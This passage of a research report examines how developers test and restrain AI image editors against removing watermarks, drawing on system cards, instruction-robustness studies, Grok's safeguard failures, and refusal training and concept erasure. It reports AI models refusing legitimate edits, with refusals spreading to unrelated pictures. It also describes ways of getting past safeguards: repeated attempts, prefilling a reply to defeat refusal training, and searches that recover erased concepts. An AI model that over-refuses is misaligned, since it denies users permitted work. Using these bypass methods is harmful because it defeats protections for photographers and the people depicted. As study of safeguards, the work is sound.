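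OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a larger automated test, which used 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. An automated grader judged each picture ten times and found that 685 broke policy. The safety checks caught 658 of those and missed 27, so OpenAI reports that 99.1% of the prompts led to a safe outcome. The model's slower "thinking" mode reached 99.2%. It made far fewer pictures that broke policy (6.7% instead of 22.0%), but the checks caught a smaller share of them (87.5% instead of 96.1%).

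The grader compared each picture with OpenAI's policy. If the policy doesn't cover watermarks, a photograph with Getty's watermark erased would count as safe. Testing more prompts with the same grader would not reveal the problem.

OpenAI broke down the results for ChatGPT Images 2.5 by type of harm. The card covers two models, and both had their highest rate of unsafe pictures (2.86% and 3.27%) in a category called "Nonviolent & Violent Wrongdoing". Copyright infringement could fall under nonviolent wrongdoing, but OpenAI does not define the term. The "Other" category includes "image-based requests", which is just as vague. OpenAI may therefore have tested watermark removal under another name.

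### Google's and xAI's cards

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025) came out on 15 April, a month after the watermark posts. It gives five safety results, all for the model's written answers. Compared with the older Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, policy violations fell by one percentage point in answers to text and rose by 1.5 points in answers about pictures. Neither the safety results nor the performance benchmarks cover pictures that the model made.

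Google described wider testing, in which specialist teams attacked the model and evaluators outside the development team used prompts that they kept from the developers. An internal Responsibility and Safety Council also reviewed early assessments of "novel model capabilities". Image generation was new to the Gemini series, so it was an obvious subject for review, but Google did not publish what the council considered.

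Google DeepMind's later cards, *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026), cover dedicated image models. All three list the same six kinds of harmful content and give no safety figures for pictures. *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* for more detail, but the safety figures there are again for written answers. Google DeepMind's product page for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, also known as Nano Banana 2, mentions tests for child safety and representation but gives no results.

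| Model and date of card | Harms named | Safety result for generated pictures | Removal of ownership marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o image generation, March 2025 | Child safety, erotic content, violence, abuse and hate, illegal instructions, public figures, living artists' styles, bias | 97.1% not unsafe on red teamers' conversations | Not mentioned |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0, April 2026 | All of OpenAI's safety categories, such as violence and sexual content, plus biological weapons | 99.1% safe on adversarial prompts | Not mentioned |
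| ChatGPT Images 2.5, September 2026 | Sexual content, hate, violence, extremism, self-harm, politics, abuse, wrongdoing, "Other", plus biological and cyber risks | 1.09% and 1.41% unsafe on adversarial prompts (two models) | Not named, but two vague categories could include it |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, April 2025 | Google's content policies, not listed | None | Not mentioned |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image, 3.1 Flash Image and 3.1 Flash-Lite Image, November 2025 to June 2026 | Child sexual abuse, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit content, medical advice against scientific consensus | None | Not mentioned |

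The percentages are not comparable between rows because OpenAI changed its prompts and scoring method. Both companies have published newer cards. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists one for ChatGPT Images 2.6, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists one for Nano Banana 2.1, updated on 6 October 2026.

Google published far more about how well its models edit. For Gemini 3 Pro Image, people compared edited pictures from several models, and Google converted their choices into scores using Elo, the rating system used in chess. The model scored 1202 at editing text in pictures, while its predecessor scored 1001. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means people preferred the newer model's result about three times in four. Google also rated the editing of objects and backgrounds. These skills are close to those needed to remove watermarks, but Google measured them as signs of quality.

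xAI's published cards mostly concern text. In xAI's *Trust & Safety*, the company promises a detailed card for each of its "frontier models", but no card for Grok Imagine, its image and video tool, appears to be public. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* describes that model as "primarily a text model". According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the company filters requests about subjects such as biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse.

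xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes training the model to refuse requests with "a clear intent to violate the law". By that standard, Grok should probably carry out a plain request to remove a watermark, because the words alone don't show whether the user has permission.

### Tests by outside researchers

*Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, a November 2026 study of how image-editing models respond to unsafe requests, is the outside test that comes closest to testing watermark removal, because it gave models pictures to alter. Other researchers have mainly asked models for new pictures. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) covers two image generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. In a much smaller trial, *Safety Evaluation of Google’s Gemini Nano Banana Image Model*, two people sorted each picture into one of three classes.

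| Test | What the researchers did | Result | Could it have counted an erased watermark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* | Asked for harmful and harmless edits to safe and unsafe pictures | Gemini blocked 87.1% of harmful requests | No, it covers other harms |
| *A Safety Report* | Asked for new pictures from written prompts | 52% safe for Nano Banana Pro, 40% for Seedream 4.5 | No, there was no uploaded picture to alter |
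| *Safety Evaluation of Google’s Gemini Nano Banana Image Model* | Made 24 attempts, which produced 21 pictures | Frequent unsafe content | No, the only classes were safe, suggestive and explicit |

Models can differ in how they handle risky prompts as well as in how often they refuse them. *A Safety Report* says that Nano Banana Pro often changed a risky prompt and drew something milder, while Seedream tended either to block the request or to produce a highly unpleasant picture. A test that records only whether the result is safe would treat Nano Banana Pro's milder picture much like a failed attempt at the requested one. Testers studying watermarks would similarly need to determine whether an image editor can't remove the mark or avoids removing it.

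Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews technology for families, has also tested Grok, including its image tools, on its app, website and X account. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable", citing safety failures, poor age checks and failing content moderation.

### Four explanations for Gemini 2.0 Flash

There are at least four possible explanations for why Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash without publicly warning that it removed watermarks. Perhaps nobody checked for this ability. Testers may have checked but failed to elicit it. They may have seen it and not counted it as a harm. Or Google may have known about the problem and accepted it because the release was experimental.

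Google's testers quite plausibly never checked for watermark removal. Google describes its red teams as working "across the policies and desiderata", and its later model cards list six policy areas that don't include copyright. A team working through that list would have little reason to upload a watermarked stock photograph. But the cards list only the main harms that Google tries to prevent, and its testers may have tried other things.

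Weak elicitation is harder to believe, since users removed watermarks with ordinary requests and no special technique, but the public reports can't rule it out. A tester could have been unlucky. Removal worked in one of Xataka On's two attempts, and if it usually worked half the time, three attempts would all fail one time in eight. Google's testers may also have used an earlier version that was worse at removing watermarks.

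Google's testers may have seen the model remove watermarks and dismissed it. In response to the reports, the company said that using its tools to infringe copyright broke its terms of service, so it regarded infringement as misuse. But it could still have treated misuse as the user's responsibility rather than a fault in the model. A tester who saw a logo vanish from a photograph might have recorded a successful edit. No public document shows whether this happened.

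There is better evidence that the release was experimental. Google said so at the time, asked developers for feedback, and still described image output as "experimental" in the April card, a month after it learned about the watermark removal. Google therefore accepted the problem after release by keeping the feature available, although it may have restricted some requests without announcing it. The public record doesn't show that anyone at Google knew about the problem before release, so it doesn't show that Google accepted it then.

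Several of these explanations could be true at once. For instance, an engineer might have noticed the ability while trying out object removal and never mentioned it to a safety team that wasn't looking for it. The prompts that testers used, their reports and the feedback from trusted testers would help show which explanations are right, but Google has published none of them.

### How many tests it takes

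A developer can also miss an ability by chance. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 concerns watermarks, and the developer tests 5,000 requests drawn at random from ordinary use. The chance that at least one of them concerns watermarks is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 ≈ 39%

The developer would need about 30,000 requests to raise that chance to 95%. The 1 in 10,000 figure is only an illustration, since developers don't appear to have published the real share.

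Testers discover the ability only if the sample includes such a request, the edit works, and somebody notices. If the model removes the mark half the time, the chance that the 5,000 tests include a successful removal is 22%. If reviewers also notice only one in five successes, because a clean photograph looks harmless, their chance of discovering the ability falls to 5%.

Users make far more requests after a public release. At the same rate, a million requests would include about 100 concerning watermarks, which may be why a user posted about the ability within three days. Whether Google's trusted testers should have found it earlier depends on how many requests they made, which Google has not said. If they made 5,000, more likely than not none would have concerned watermarks, but if they made 100,000, about ten would have.

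OpenAI designed most of the test prompts in its cards to break particular policies, so the tests were not random samples. This is a sensible way to find rare, serious harms, but a subject outside those policies might never come up, however many prompts the company writes.

Once someone thinks to try watermark removal, the ability is easy to find. If the model succeeds half the time, five attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one success.

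It takes many more tests to show that a safeguard works. Suppose a developer blocks watermark removal, tries 300 targeted requests and sees no failures. If the block actually failed 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 tests would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, the developer can therefore say only that the failure rate is probably below about 1%. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3/n after n tests with no failures. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the developer would need 3,000 tests without a failure.

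A 1% failure rate can still matter to photographers because users can try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past the block, someone who makes 69 attempts has an even chance of succeeding at least once. Few parents would try that many times, but a program could easily do so.

Some published results on other harms come from small samples. OpenAI tested GPT-4o with 25 human-made examples of requests for illegal instructions and reported a score of 99.9%. There were presumably no failures, because a single one would have lowered the score to 96%. If so, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 11%.

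In the card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, the rate of unsafe extremist pictures fell from 2.56% for the previous model to zero. Those percentages would fit a set of 39 prompts, in which case the improvement was one picture. OpenAI notes that none of the differences between the models in the rate of unsafe pictures shown was statistically significant.

These limits apply only to requests like the ones tested. OpenAI acknowledges that its findings apply to "a fixed adversarial test set" and the safeguards it tested. A developer could try 300 versions of "remove the watermark" without learning how its product responds to "clean this up".

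### Using a model to search for abilities

Developers could look for abilities more widely, instead of testing only for harms they have already listed. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) describe a way to automate the search. One language model acts as a scientist and another, which can be a copy of the first, is its subject. The process runs in a loop:

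1. The scientist model looks at earlier tasks and invents a new one, with instructions and a way to score it.
2. The program discards the task if it is too similar to earlier ones.
3. The subject model attempts the task, and an automatic judge scores the answer.
4. The program adds the task and its result to an archive, which the scientist model uses to think of further tasks.

Lu and colleagues applied this method to models in the GPT, Claude and Llama families. It generated thousands of different tasks, which they grouped into dozens of broader areas of ability and failure. The automatic scores agreed well with human judgements of the answers.

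The rarity of watermark requests should be less of a problem for this search than for random sampling, because the program looks for tasks unlike those it has already tried. Wiedemer and colleagues did a smaller search by hand with their 62 tasks for Veo 3.

Lu and colleagues tested language models, so a developer would have to adapt the method to pictures. The scientist model could take a clean photograph, lay text over it and prompt the editor to remove it. The judge could then compare the result with the clean original. A published list of edits would also help, such as the 2026 catalogue that includes "Remove Copyright Symbol".

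Developers can also get ideas for tests from how people use released models. When Google tested the quality of Gemini 3 Pro Image, it included popular uses it had observed on the previous version. Searching the same material for requests about watermarks could give the safety team realistic prompts, although it can't reveal an unexpected ability before a model's first version is released.

A wide search can still miss an ability because it only tests tasks that the scientist model proposes, and a model trained to avoid copyright infringement might not propose removing an agency's logo. The results also take time to review. If a search produces 3,000 tasks, a person spending two minutes on each needs 100 hours.

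Deciding which abilities are harmful is harder. The judge in the loop scores whether the model completed the task, so it would count a cleanly erased logo as a success. Another model could use the developer's content policy to flag harmful abilities, but if the policy omits ownership marks, that model would also miss the ability to remove them.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) discloses that the model can change people's speech in a video and that Google limited this ability. Fake speech is an obvious concern for a developer already worried about deepfakes. Watermark removal is easier to mistake for good retouching, and it is harmless when the photographer asks for it. Before testing for watermark removal, a developer would have to decide which removals count as harmful and specify who owns each test photograph and what the user has permission to do.

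## Trials of system instructions and filters

To stop its model from removing other people's watermarks, a developer can write a rule into the system instructions, add a filter, or retrain the model. Developers usually try instructions and filters first. Nobody appears to have published a trial of either against watermark removal, so the best evidence comes from experiments with other rules and from the restrictions on Grok's image editing in early 2026.

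### Why developers start outside the weights

A developer can add a sentence to the system instructions in minutes, at almost no cost, and delete it the same day if it causes problems. Retraining the model takes computing time and new tests, and it can weaken abilities that customers pay for.

OpenAI relied on this flexibility when it launched GPT-4o's image generator. It initially blocked edits to photographs of children, but said it would consider allowing them later if it could do so safely. It described its refusal to copy living artists' styles as a conservative approach while it learned how artists used the tool. Public figures could also opt out of being depicted. Developers can handle such a request by adding a name to a filter's list, whereas retraining the model for each name would be slow.

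Instructions and filters can also differ between products, and may have differed between Google's Gemini app and AI Studio. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that the API, even on a low moderation setting, rejected image requests that ChatGPT always accepted. This is only one customer's account.

OpenAI was already using such restraints before GPT-4o could generate images. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card*, from October 2023, lists prompt classifiers and refusals by ChatGPT, in addition to changes to the image model itself.

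The check on user prompts has since changed. In April 2026 OpenAI described it as a set of "safety text classifiers". By September, for ChatGPT Images 2.5, it described "special-purpose safety prompts" and policy checks by a language model. If the safety prompts are written instructions to a language model, as their name suggests, OpenAI could extend the check to watermarks by editing them. But the check would then depend on how reliably the model follows those instructions.

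### How much each check catches

OpenAI's checks on prompts and on finished pictures overlap, but each catches some pictures that the other misses. The test in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) produced 685 pictures that broke policy. OpenAI reports how many each check caught, which gives these counts:

| | Picture check caught | Picture check missed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt check caught | 469 | 60 |
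| Prompt check missed | 129 | 27 |

The picture check missed 87 pictures, the prompt check missed 156, and 27 got past both. If the checks had failed independently, about 20 would have got past both (87 × 156/685), so a picture that got past one check was somewhat more likely to get past the other.

The picture check would probably be much less useful against watermark removal, because a photograph without its logo looks like any other. If it had caught nothing in this test, 156 pictures would have got through instead of 27. In the model's slower thinking mode, the prompt check caught only 222 of 464 pictures that broke policy. Comparing the upload with the request, which OpenAI now does, might catch some of the pictures that the picture check would miss.

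The figures for ChatGPT Images 2.5 also suggest that some harms are harder to filter than others. For one of its two models, the safeguards blocked more than 99% of unsafe results in the sexual category but only 78% in the wrongdoing category, the lowest of nine, possibly because nudity is visible in a picture while wrongdoing often depends on how someone intends to use it. Watermark removal presents the same difficulty, since its legality can depend on permission.

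### What these restraints leave in place

An instruction not to remove watermarks does not reduce a model's ability to remove them, so anyone who can use the same model without that instruction can still use its full ability to do so.

The most common case in which the system instructions from a model maker's app don't apply is when another company builds its own product on the model through an API, because that company normally writes its own instructions. The model maker can still put checks on the API. OpenAI said that its chat model could refuse image requests in both ChatGPT and the API. So if a model runs on the maker's own computers, any difference in safeguards between the app and the API is partly the maker's choice. Once the maker publishes the weights, it can no longer enforce instructions or filters.

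The model also can't verify who owns a picture. Developers can instruct it to refuse unless the user has permission, but it usually has only the user's word for that.

### Tests with conflicting instructions

A system instruction is useful only if the model follows it when a user asks for something else. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of formatting rules that a model can't both follow. For example, the system instructions might require at least ten sentences while the user asked for fewer than five. The researchers combined 100 writing tasks with six such pairs and put each rule of a pair in the system instructions in turn, for a total of 1,200 tests.

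When the six models had only one rule, they followed it 74.8% to 90.8% of the time. When the rules conflicted, the worst model followed the system instruction 9.6% of the time on average, and the best 45.8%.

Stronger wording helped, but not reliably. Telling GPT-4o that it must always follow the system's rule raised its compliance from 47.0% to 63.8% with short prompts, but only from 35.8% to 40.7% with longer, more detailed ones. Labelling both rules and stating which took priority had a larger effect, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet's compliance from 20.3% to 76.8%. Geng and colleagues consider such labels impractical in many products because the developer can't know in advance what a user will type.

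These results may understate how well instructions would prevent watermark removal. Formatting rules are arbitrary, and a request for a short answer gives little sign of wrongdoing. A request to remove a watermark might infringe copyright, and some chat models apparently refused such requests in 2025. Geng and colleagues also found that models had strong biases, such as favoring lowercase over capital letters, which often outweighed the stated priority. An instruction that fits a model's existing biases should therefore be easier to enforce. An image-editing model might be inclined to refuse requests that could infringe copyright, but it might also be inclined to carry out any edit it receives.

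Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, used more realistic instructions. They took 14 sets from assistants published on OpenAI's GPT Store and a similar site, HuggingChat, and edited them for clarity. They wrote 239 user messages, some compatible with the instructions and some in conflict with them. In one conflict, the assistant was supposed to write only sales emails, and the user asked for an email about cancelling a television subscription.

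GPT-4o judged the answers, and its judgments matched the researchers' on 94% of a sample of 134. GPT-4o itself passed 65.3% of the tests, while OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, passed 83.3%.

GPT-4o's results varied widely from test to test:

| Test | What the model had to do | GPT-4o's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mu and colleagues, rules from earlier research | Keep to the rules of simple security tasks and games when a user challenged them | 91.7% |
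| Mu and colleagues, handwritten messages | Follow a realistic assistant's instructions | 65.3% |
| Mu and colleagues, distractions | Return to its instructions after 5 to 20 examples of an unrelated task | 54.6% |
| Geng and colleagues | Follow the system's formatting rule instead of the user's | 40.8% |

The two teams used different versions of GPT-4o, released a few months apart, and scored the answers differently. Even within the work of Mu and colleagues, the best and worst results differ by 37 percentage points. A developer therefore can't assume from a general instruction-following score that a model will follow a rule about watermarks equally often.

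### Long lists of rules

Models can also break rules when no user message conflicts with them. Mu and colleagues found this when they added between 1 and 20 simple rules to the instructions for a text adventure game, each requiring the model to output certain text under certain conditions. The five models followed a few rules reasonably well, but their success rates all approached zero as the number of rules grew.

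AI products now have long lists of rules in their system instructions. The assistants that Mu and colleagues collected had an average of 5.1 rules specific enough to score as pass or fail. *AISPA* (2026), an audit of the system instructions of 88 AI products, found that products from 2024 had an average of 15.0 instructions that protected users, and those from 2025 had 38.4. The average length of the system instructions rose from about 9,000 characters to more than 30,000.

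The two counts are based on different definitions, and newer models may cope better with long lists, so the adventure game can't be used to predict how these products behave. But in a typical product, the model would now have to follow a sentence about watermarks alongside dozens of other instructions.

None of these tests involved editing a photograph. Geng and colleagues used writing tasks, and Mu and colleagues left out assistants that expected users to upload files or pictures. A watermark rule may depend on something that appears only in the uploaded image. To apply the rule to a request such as "clean this up", the model must detect the agency's name in the image, connect it with the rule, and recognise that the edit would remove the name.

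### Results from newer models

Models tested in 2026 generally do better. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), by researchers at the AI security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 configurations (models with particular settings) on 2,323 conflicts. The researchers ran every test five times and added 365 controls without a conflict.

The models followed the system instructions 84.6% of the time on average when a user's request conflicted with them, but 69.6% of the time when the conflicting text came from a tool, such as an email the model had looked up. Overall scores for individual configurations ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%.

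The 84.6% average is far above the averages Geng and colleagues found when they did not label the rules, but the tests are too different to attribute the whole gap to better models. McCauley and colleagues included limits on topics, disclosure and tool use as well as formatting rules.

When system and user instructions conflicted, the models were worst at obeying limits on which tools they could use. This may matter for image editing, because a chat model that sends edits to a separate image generator refuses an edit by not calling the generator. A watermark rule is more complicated than a ban on a tool, since the model has to call the generator for most edits and avoid calling it for a few.

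The researchers also included indirect requests, which don't mention a rule but would break it if fulfilled. They found that the effect of a request's wording varied between models. A developer would therefore need to test its watermark rule on its own model, using both plain and indirect requests.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found that some of the eight models it tested tended to follow the system instructions, some tended to follow the user, and others behaved much the same wherever an instruction appeared. In Google's Gemma 4 family, larger models gave more weight to the system instructions. Larger models had not consistently done better in earlier tests by Geng and colleagues, where GPT-4o did slightly worse than its smaller version.

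The study also examined the internal signals of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model that usually followed the user over the system. The researchers could tell from these signals which instruction the model would follow. Adjusting the signals raised its compliance with system instructions from 13% to 53%, but the researchers tried this on only four conflicts. The tests covered formatting, wording and style, and the researchers leave open whether safety rules work the same way.

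*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) ran a more realistic test, using the system instructions that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. With the instructions in place, unwanted habits that the models had learned in post-training appeared much less often, but did not disappear. This suggests that system instructions could reduce watermark removal but might not prevent it entirely.

An instruction can even increase violations. *SOCpilot* (2026) tested two models on 200 computer-security incidents, with and without a written policy in the prompt. With the policy, GPT-5.2 broke the rules slightly less often, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke them much more often, a change comparable to a rise from 10% to 60%. Using ordinary code to delete steps that broke the policy reduced the risk without reducing how much of the task the models covered.

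All the violations involved steps that needed approval. A program can easily enforce such a rule if it has a record of who approved what, but an image editor rarely has a record of who may alter a photograph.

### Several attempts at the same request

Suppose an instruction against removing watermarks holds 95% of the time, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is:

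1 − 0.95^3 ≈ 14%

After ten attempts it is 40%. At the average rate that McCauley and colleagues measured, 84.6%, three attempts would succeed 39% of the time.

However, attempts may not be independent. If the model always fails on the same 5% of photographs and always refuses the rest, the chance stays at 5% no matter how often a user tries again. Real products probably fall somewhere between this case and full independence. Running the same request several times, rather than once, would help a developer find out where its product falls.

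A filter reduces the risk further if it fails in different cases from the instruction. If 5% of attempts get past the instruction and the filter misses one in ten of those, a single attempt removes the watermark 0.5% of the time, and at least one of three attempts removes it about 1.5% of the time. But a vague request with a watermarked photograph could get past both for the same reason, as OpenAI's overlapping checks suggest.

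Repeated attempts also leave a record. OpenAI says it looks for continuing patterns of biological misuse and suspends some of the accounts responsible. A developer could likewise look for and suspend accounts that upload hundreds of watermarked agency previews, though this would hardly affect a parent who uploads one school portrait.

### The restrictions on Grok's image editing

The best-documented attempt to restrict image editing after release concerns sexualised pictures. The German broadcaster DW reported that people had used Grok's new editing feature on a mass scale to undress women and children in photographs (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). A post from Grok's account on X admitted "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes.

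On 9 January 2026, X users found they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit pictures. But according to Bloomberg, the separate Grok app still let people generate pictures without subscribing. On 14 January, X also announced technical restrictions that stopped Grok from posting sexualised images publicly on X, with further limits in unspecified places where such images are illegal.

Nine Reuters reporters then tested the Grok chatbot with clothed photographs of themselves and one another, as Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes. They asked for sexualised or humiliating versions and often said that the person had not consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the counts:

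| Dates of test | Requests | Sexualised images produced | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate in the second test came from a change to the model, a change of policy or chance. If the true rate had stayed the same, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Neither X nor xAI said what they had changed between the tests.

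The restrictions reduced the flood of sexualised images from Grok's public account on X, but the chatbot continued to make them for the reporters. A company can therefore largely keep an ability from showing up in public while people can still use it elsewhere. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reported that a think tank found nudity or sexual activity in most of the Grok content it examined in mid-January. That finding doesn't show how much the restrictions reduced such content, because it includes no comparison with earlier weeks.

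The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok failed to produce a sexualised image in 24 of reporters' 98 requests. Only seven replies called the request inappropriate. In other cases Grok gave no answer, returned a general error message or showed a different person. Counting all of these as refusals would overstate how often a safeguard had worked.

The reporters also sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, which all declined every time. This suggests that a company can restrain an image product much better than xAI did, although the test can't separate the effects of instructions, filters and training.

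Watermark removal is harder to detect from the text of a request, because someone who uploads a stock preview has no reason to mention that they haven't paid for it. The reporters often told Grok that the person had not consented, so a filter could have found the problem in the text. In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first test, they had also warned that the person was particularly vulnerable.

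### Ownership and over-refusal

The simplest policy is to refuse every request to remove text or a logo laid over a photograph. This would stop people removing an agency's name, but it would also stop them removing the date stamp from an old holiday picture or a firm removing its former logo from its own product photographs. All three requests involve lettering on top of a picture, and the watermark detectors tested on LAION's pictures often confused one kind of lettering with another.

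Bonk (2026) reported in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* that Google had made its own AI label optional. Google avoided this problem because it controls the label and doesn't need a photographer's permission to leave it off. To remove someone else's mark, it would need to know what the owner had agreed to.

OpenAI's tests show that a small gain in safety can come with a larger increase in over-refusal. On one set of prompts, which a model had written to probe OpenAI's policies, the chat model's refusals raised the share of results that didn't break policy from 96.9% to 97.5%, but lowered the share of permitted requests that went through from 89.9% to 83.0%.

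On prompts that reflected everyday use, the full system refused 0.7% of permitted requests, compared with 14.4% of those in the red teamers' conversations. Removing a date stamp is an everyday request, but it resembles a forbidden one, so its refusal rate could fall anywhere between these two. Suppose a product receives 1,000 removal requests, of which 900 are legitimate. At the lower rate, it would wrongly refuse about 6 legitimate requests. At the higher rate, it would wrongly refuse about 130, which is more than the 100 infringing requests it could correctly refuse.

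Filters on uploaded pictures make similar mistakes. When OpenAI tested its classifier for photographs of children, one in five of the pictures it labelled as children showed something else. OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children. This caution is easy to justify for child safety, but harder to justify for watermarks, where it would mean refusing many harmless edits to protect the price of a stock photograph.

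The effects can also spread beyond the forbidden edit, as in the ChatGPT conversations where a refused watermark request led to refusals of unrelated pictures. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o's image generator, its head of model behaviour wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company was replacing "blanket refusals" on sensitive subjects with narrower rules meant to prevent actual harm.

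A narrower rule against removing watermarks might cover only the names of large stock agencies. Customers who buy a licence normally get a clean copy, so few people have a good reason to remove Getty's name from a preview. The rule would still let users remove date stamps and, in most cases, their own logos. It would not protect school photographers whose mark is just a surname or the word "proof".

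Developers could also compare uploads with a database of agencies' previews. OpenAI already checks every uploaded picture against known child abuse images, so matching on this scale is possible. A match would usually identify the agency, even if the user had cropped the picture or the mark was hard to read, as long as the software could handle such changes. But it would not show whether the user had a licence. To check that, the developer would need the agency to share its sales records or confirm the user's account, and a photographer who works alone may have no system for either.

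## Trials of changing the model: refusal training, concept erasure and data filtering

A developer can also change the model's weights through refusal training, concept erasure or data filtering. *Why Instruction-Based Unlearning Fails in Diffusion Models?* (2026) found that prompt instructions alone did not reliably stop diffusion models from depicting a concept.

Nobody appears to have published a trial that tested whether any of these methods stops a model from removing visible watermarks. Researchers have mostly tried to stop models from drawing particular objects, people, artistic styles or unsafe scenes.

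### Refusal training

In refusal training, a developer collects requests that the model should decline, writes a refusal for each, and trains the model further on these examples. The developer also needs similar requests that the model should accept, or the model may learn to refuse too much. For watermarks, a developer might train the model to decline requests to clean up agency previews but accept requests to remove date stamps from holiday photographs.

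Examples that include pictures are hard to get. According to *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026), models that handle both pictures and text typically inherit their refusals from the language model inside them and get little safety training with pictures. This may help explain why the image editors in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* responded more to the wording of a request than to the picture.

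Refusal training teaches a model when to decline, but can leave its ability to draw intact. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with Janus-Pro, an open model that uses one language model both to write and to draw. They treated feet as the forbidden subject. First they trained the model to connect pictures of feet with "secondary balance units", an expression that is very rare online. Then, using only text, they trained it to refuse requests for feet, including misspelled ones, and to accept harmless requests.

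After refusal training, the model refused 89% of requests that used ordinary words for feet and none of the harmless requests. But it refused only 24% of requests that used the rare expression. When the researchers started the model's reply with the marker that begins a picture, so that it could not decline, it drew feet as well as it had before the training.

Aerni and colleagues deliberately created this weakness by teaching the model the rare expression and leaving pictures out of the refusal training. But people can ask for watermark removal in many everyday ways, so a model trained to refuse "remove the watermark" might still carry out "restore this photo". Training it on watermarked previews should help, because it could then learn to respond to the mark as well as the words.

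Developers may also be able to strengthen refusals without further training. Research on language models has found an internal signal that drives them to refuse, and *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* describes amplifying it in models that handle pictures. However, harmless pictures can also push the signal towards refusal, and attackers can exploit the signal to bypass refusals.

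### How concept erasure works

Concept erasure is meant to stop the model from producing the forbidden content at all. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that later studies often use for comparison. The method needs only the concept's name, not a collection of pictures.

A diffusion model draws by repeatedly predicting the noise in an unfinished picture and removing some of it. The prompt influences each prediction. The method reverses that influence for one concept, such as "Van Gogh":

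1. The researchers make two copies of the model. They freeze one and train the other.
2. The copy in training starts to draw a picture from the prompt "Van Gogh" and stops while the picture is still noisy.
3. The frozen copy predicts the noise in this unfinished picture twice, once with the prompt and once without any prompt.
4. The difference between the two predictions shows how the name "Van Gogh" changes the drawing. The researchers set a training target that changes it in the opposite direction.
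5. They adjust the other copy's weights so that its prediction for "Van Gogh" moves closer to the target, then repeat the process.

The training target is:

target = ε(x) − η[ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

Here x is the unfinished picture and c is the concept's name. The frozen copy's noise prediction is ε(x, c) with the name and ε(x) without it, and η sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose the prediction at one point in the picture is 0.20 without the name and 0.50 with it. The name raises the prediction by 0.30, so if η is 1, the target is 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10. After training, the name should lower the prediction by 0.30 instead.

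Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 training steps with one picture each, which is very little compared with training a model from scratch. The effect depended on which weights they adjusted. Adjusting only the cross-attention layers, which connect the words of the prompt to the picture, removed Van Gogh's style when the prompt named him and hardly affected other artists. Adjusting the other layers removed the style whatever the wording, but also took some of it out of other artists' pictures.

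They also erased ten kinds of object, each from a separate copy of the model, and checked the results with an image classifier. On average, the classifier's accuracy fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on the erased object and from 78.2% to 63.2% on the other nine. Erasing the French horn worked almost perfectly, but accuracy on the other objects dropped from 75.8% to 49.4%. Churches were hard to erase, and the model sometimes left out the crosses but kept the building.

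### Whether the knowledge is gone

Later work contradicts the claim by Gandikota and colleagues that users could not get around their method even with access to the weights. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between destroying a model's knowledge of a concept and steering the model away from it. A model that has only been steered away from a concept may still draw it if someone finds the right input.

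They tested seven erasure methods on ten objects and three artistic styles. One of their tests, textual inversion, searches for an artificial "word" that makes the model draw the erased concept. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the concept in pictures from models treated with six of the methods. ESD-x and ESD-u are the two versions of Gandikota and colleagues' method, and ESD-x adjusts only the cross-attention layers.

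| Method | Erased concept, ordinary prompt | Erased concept, after the search | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |
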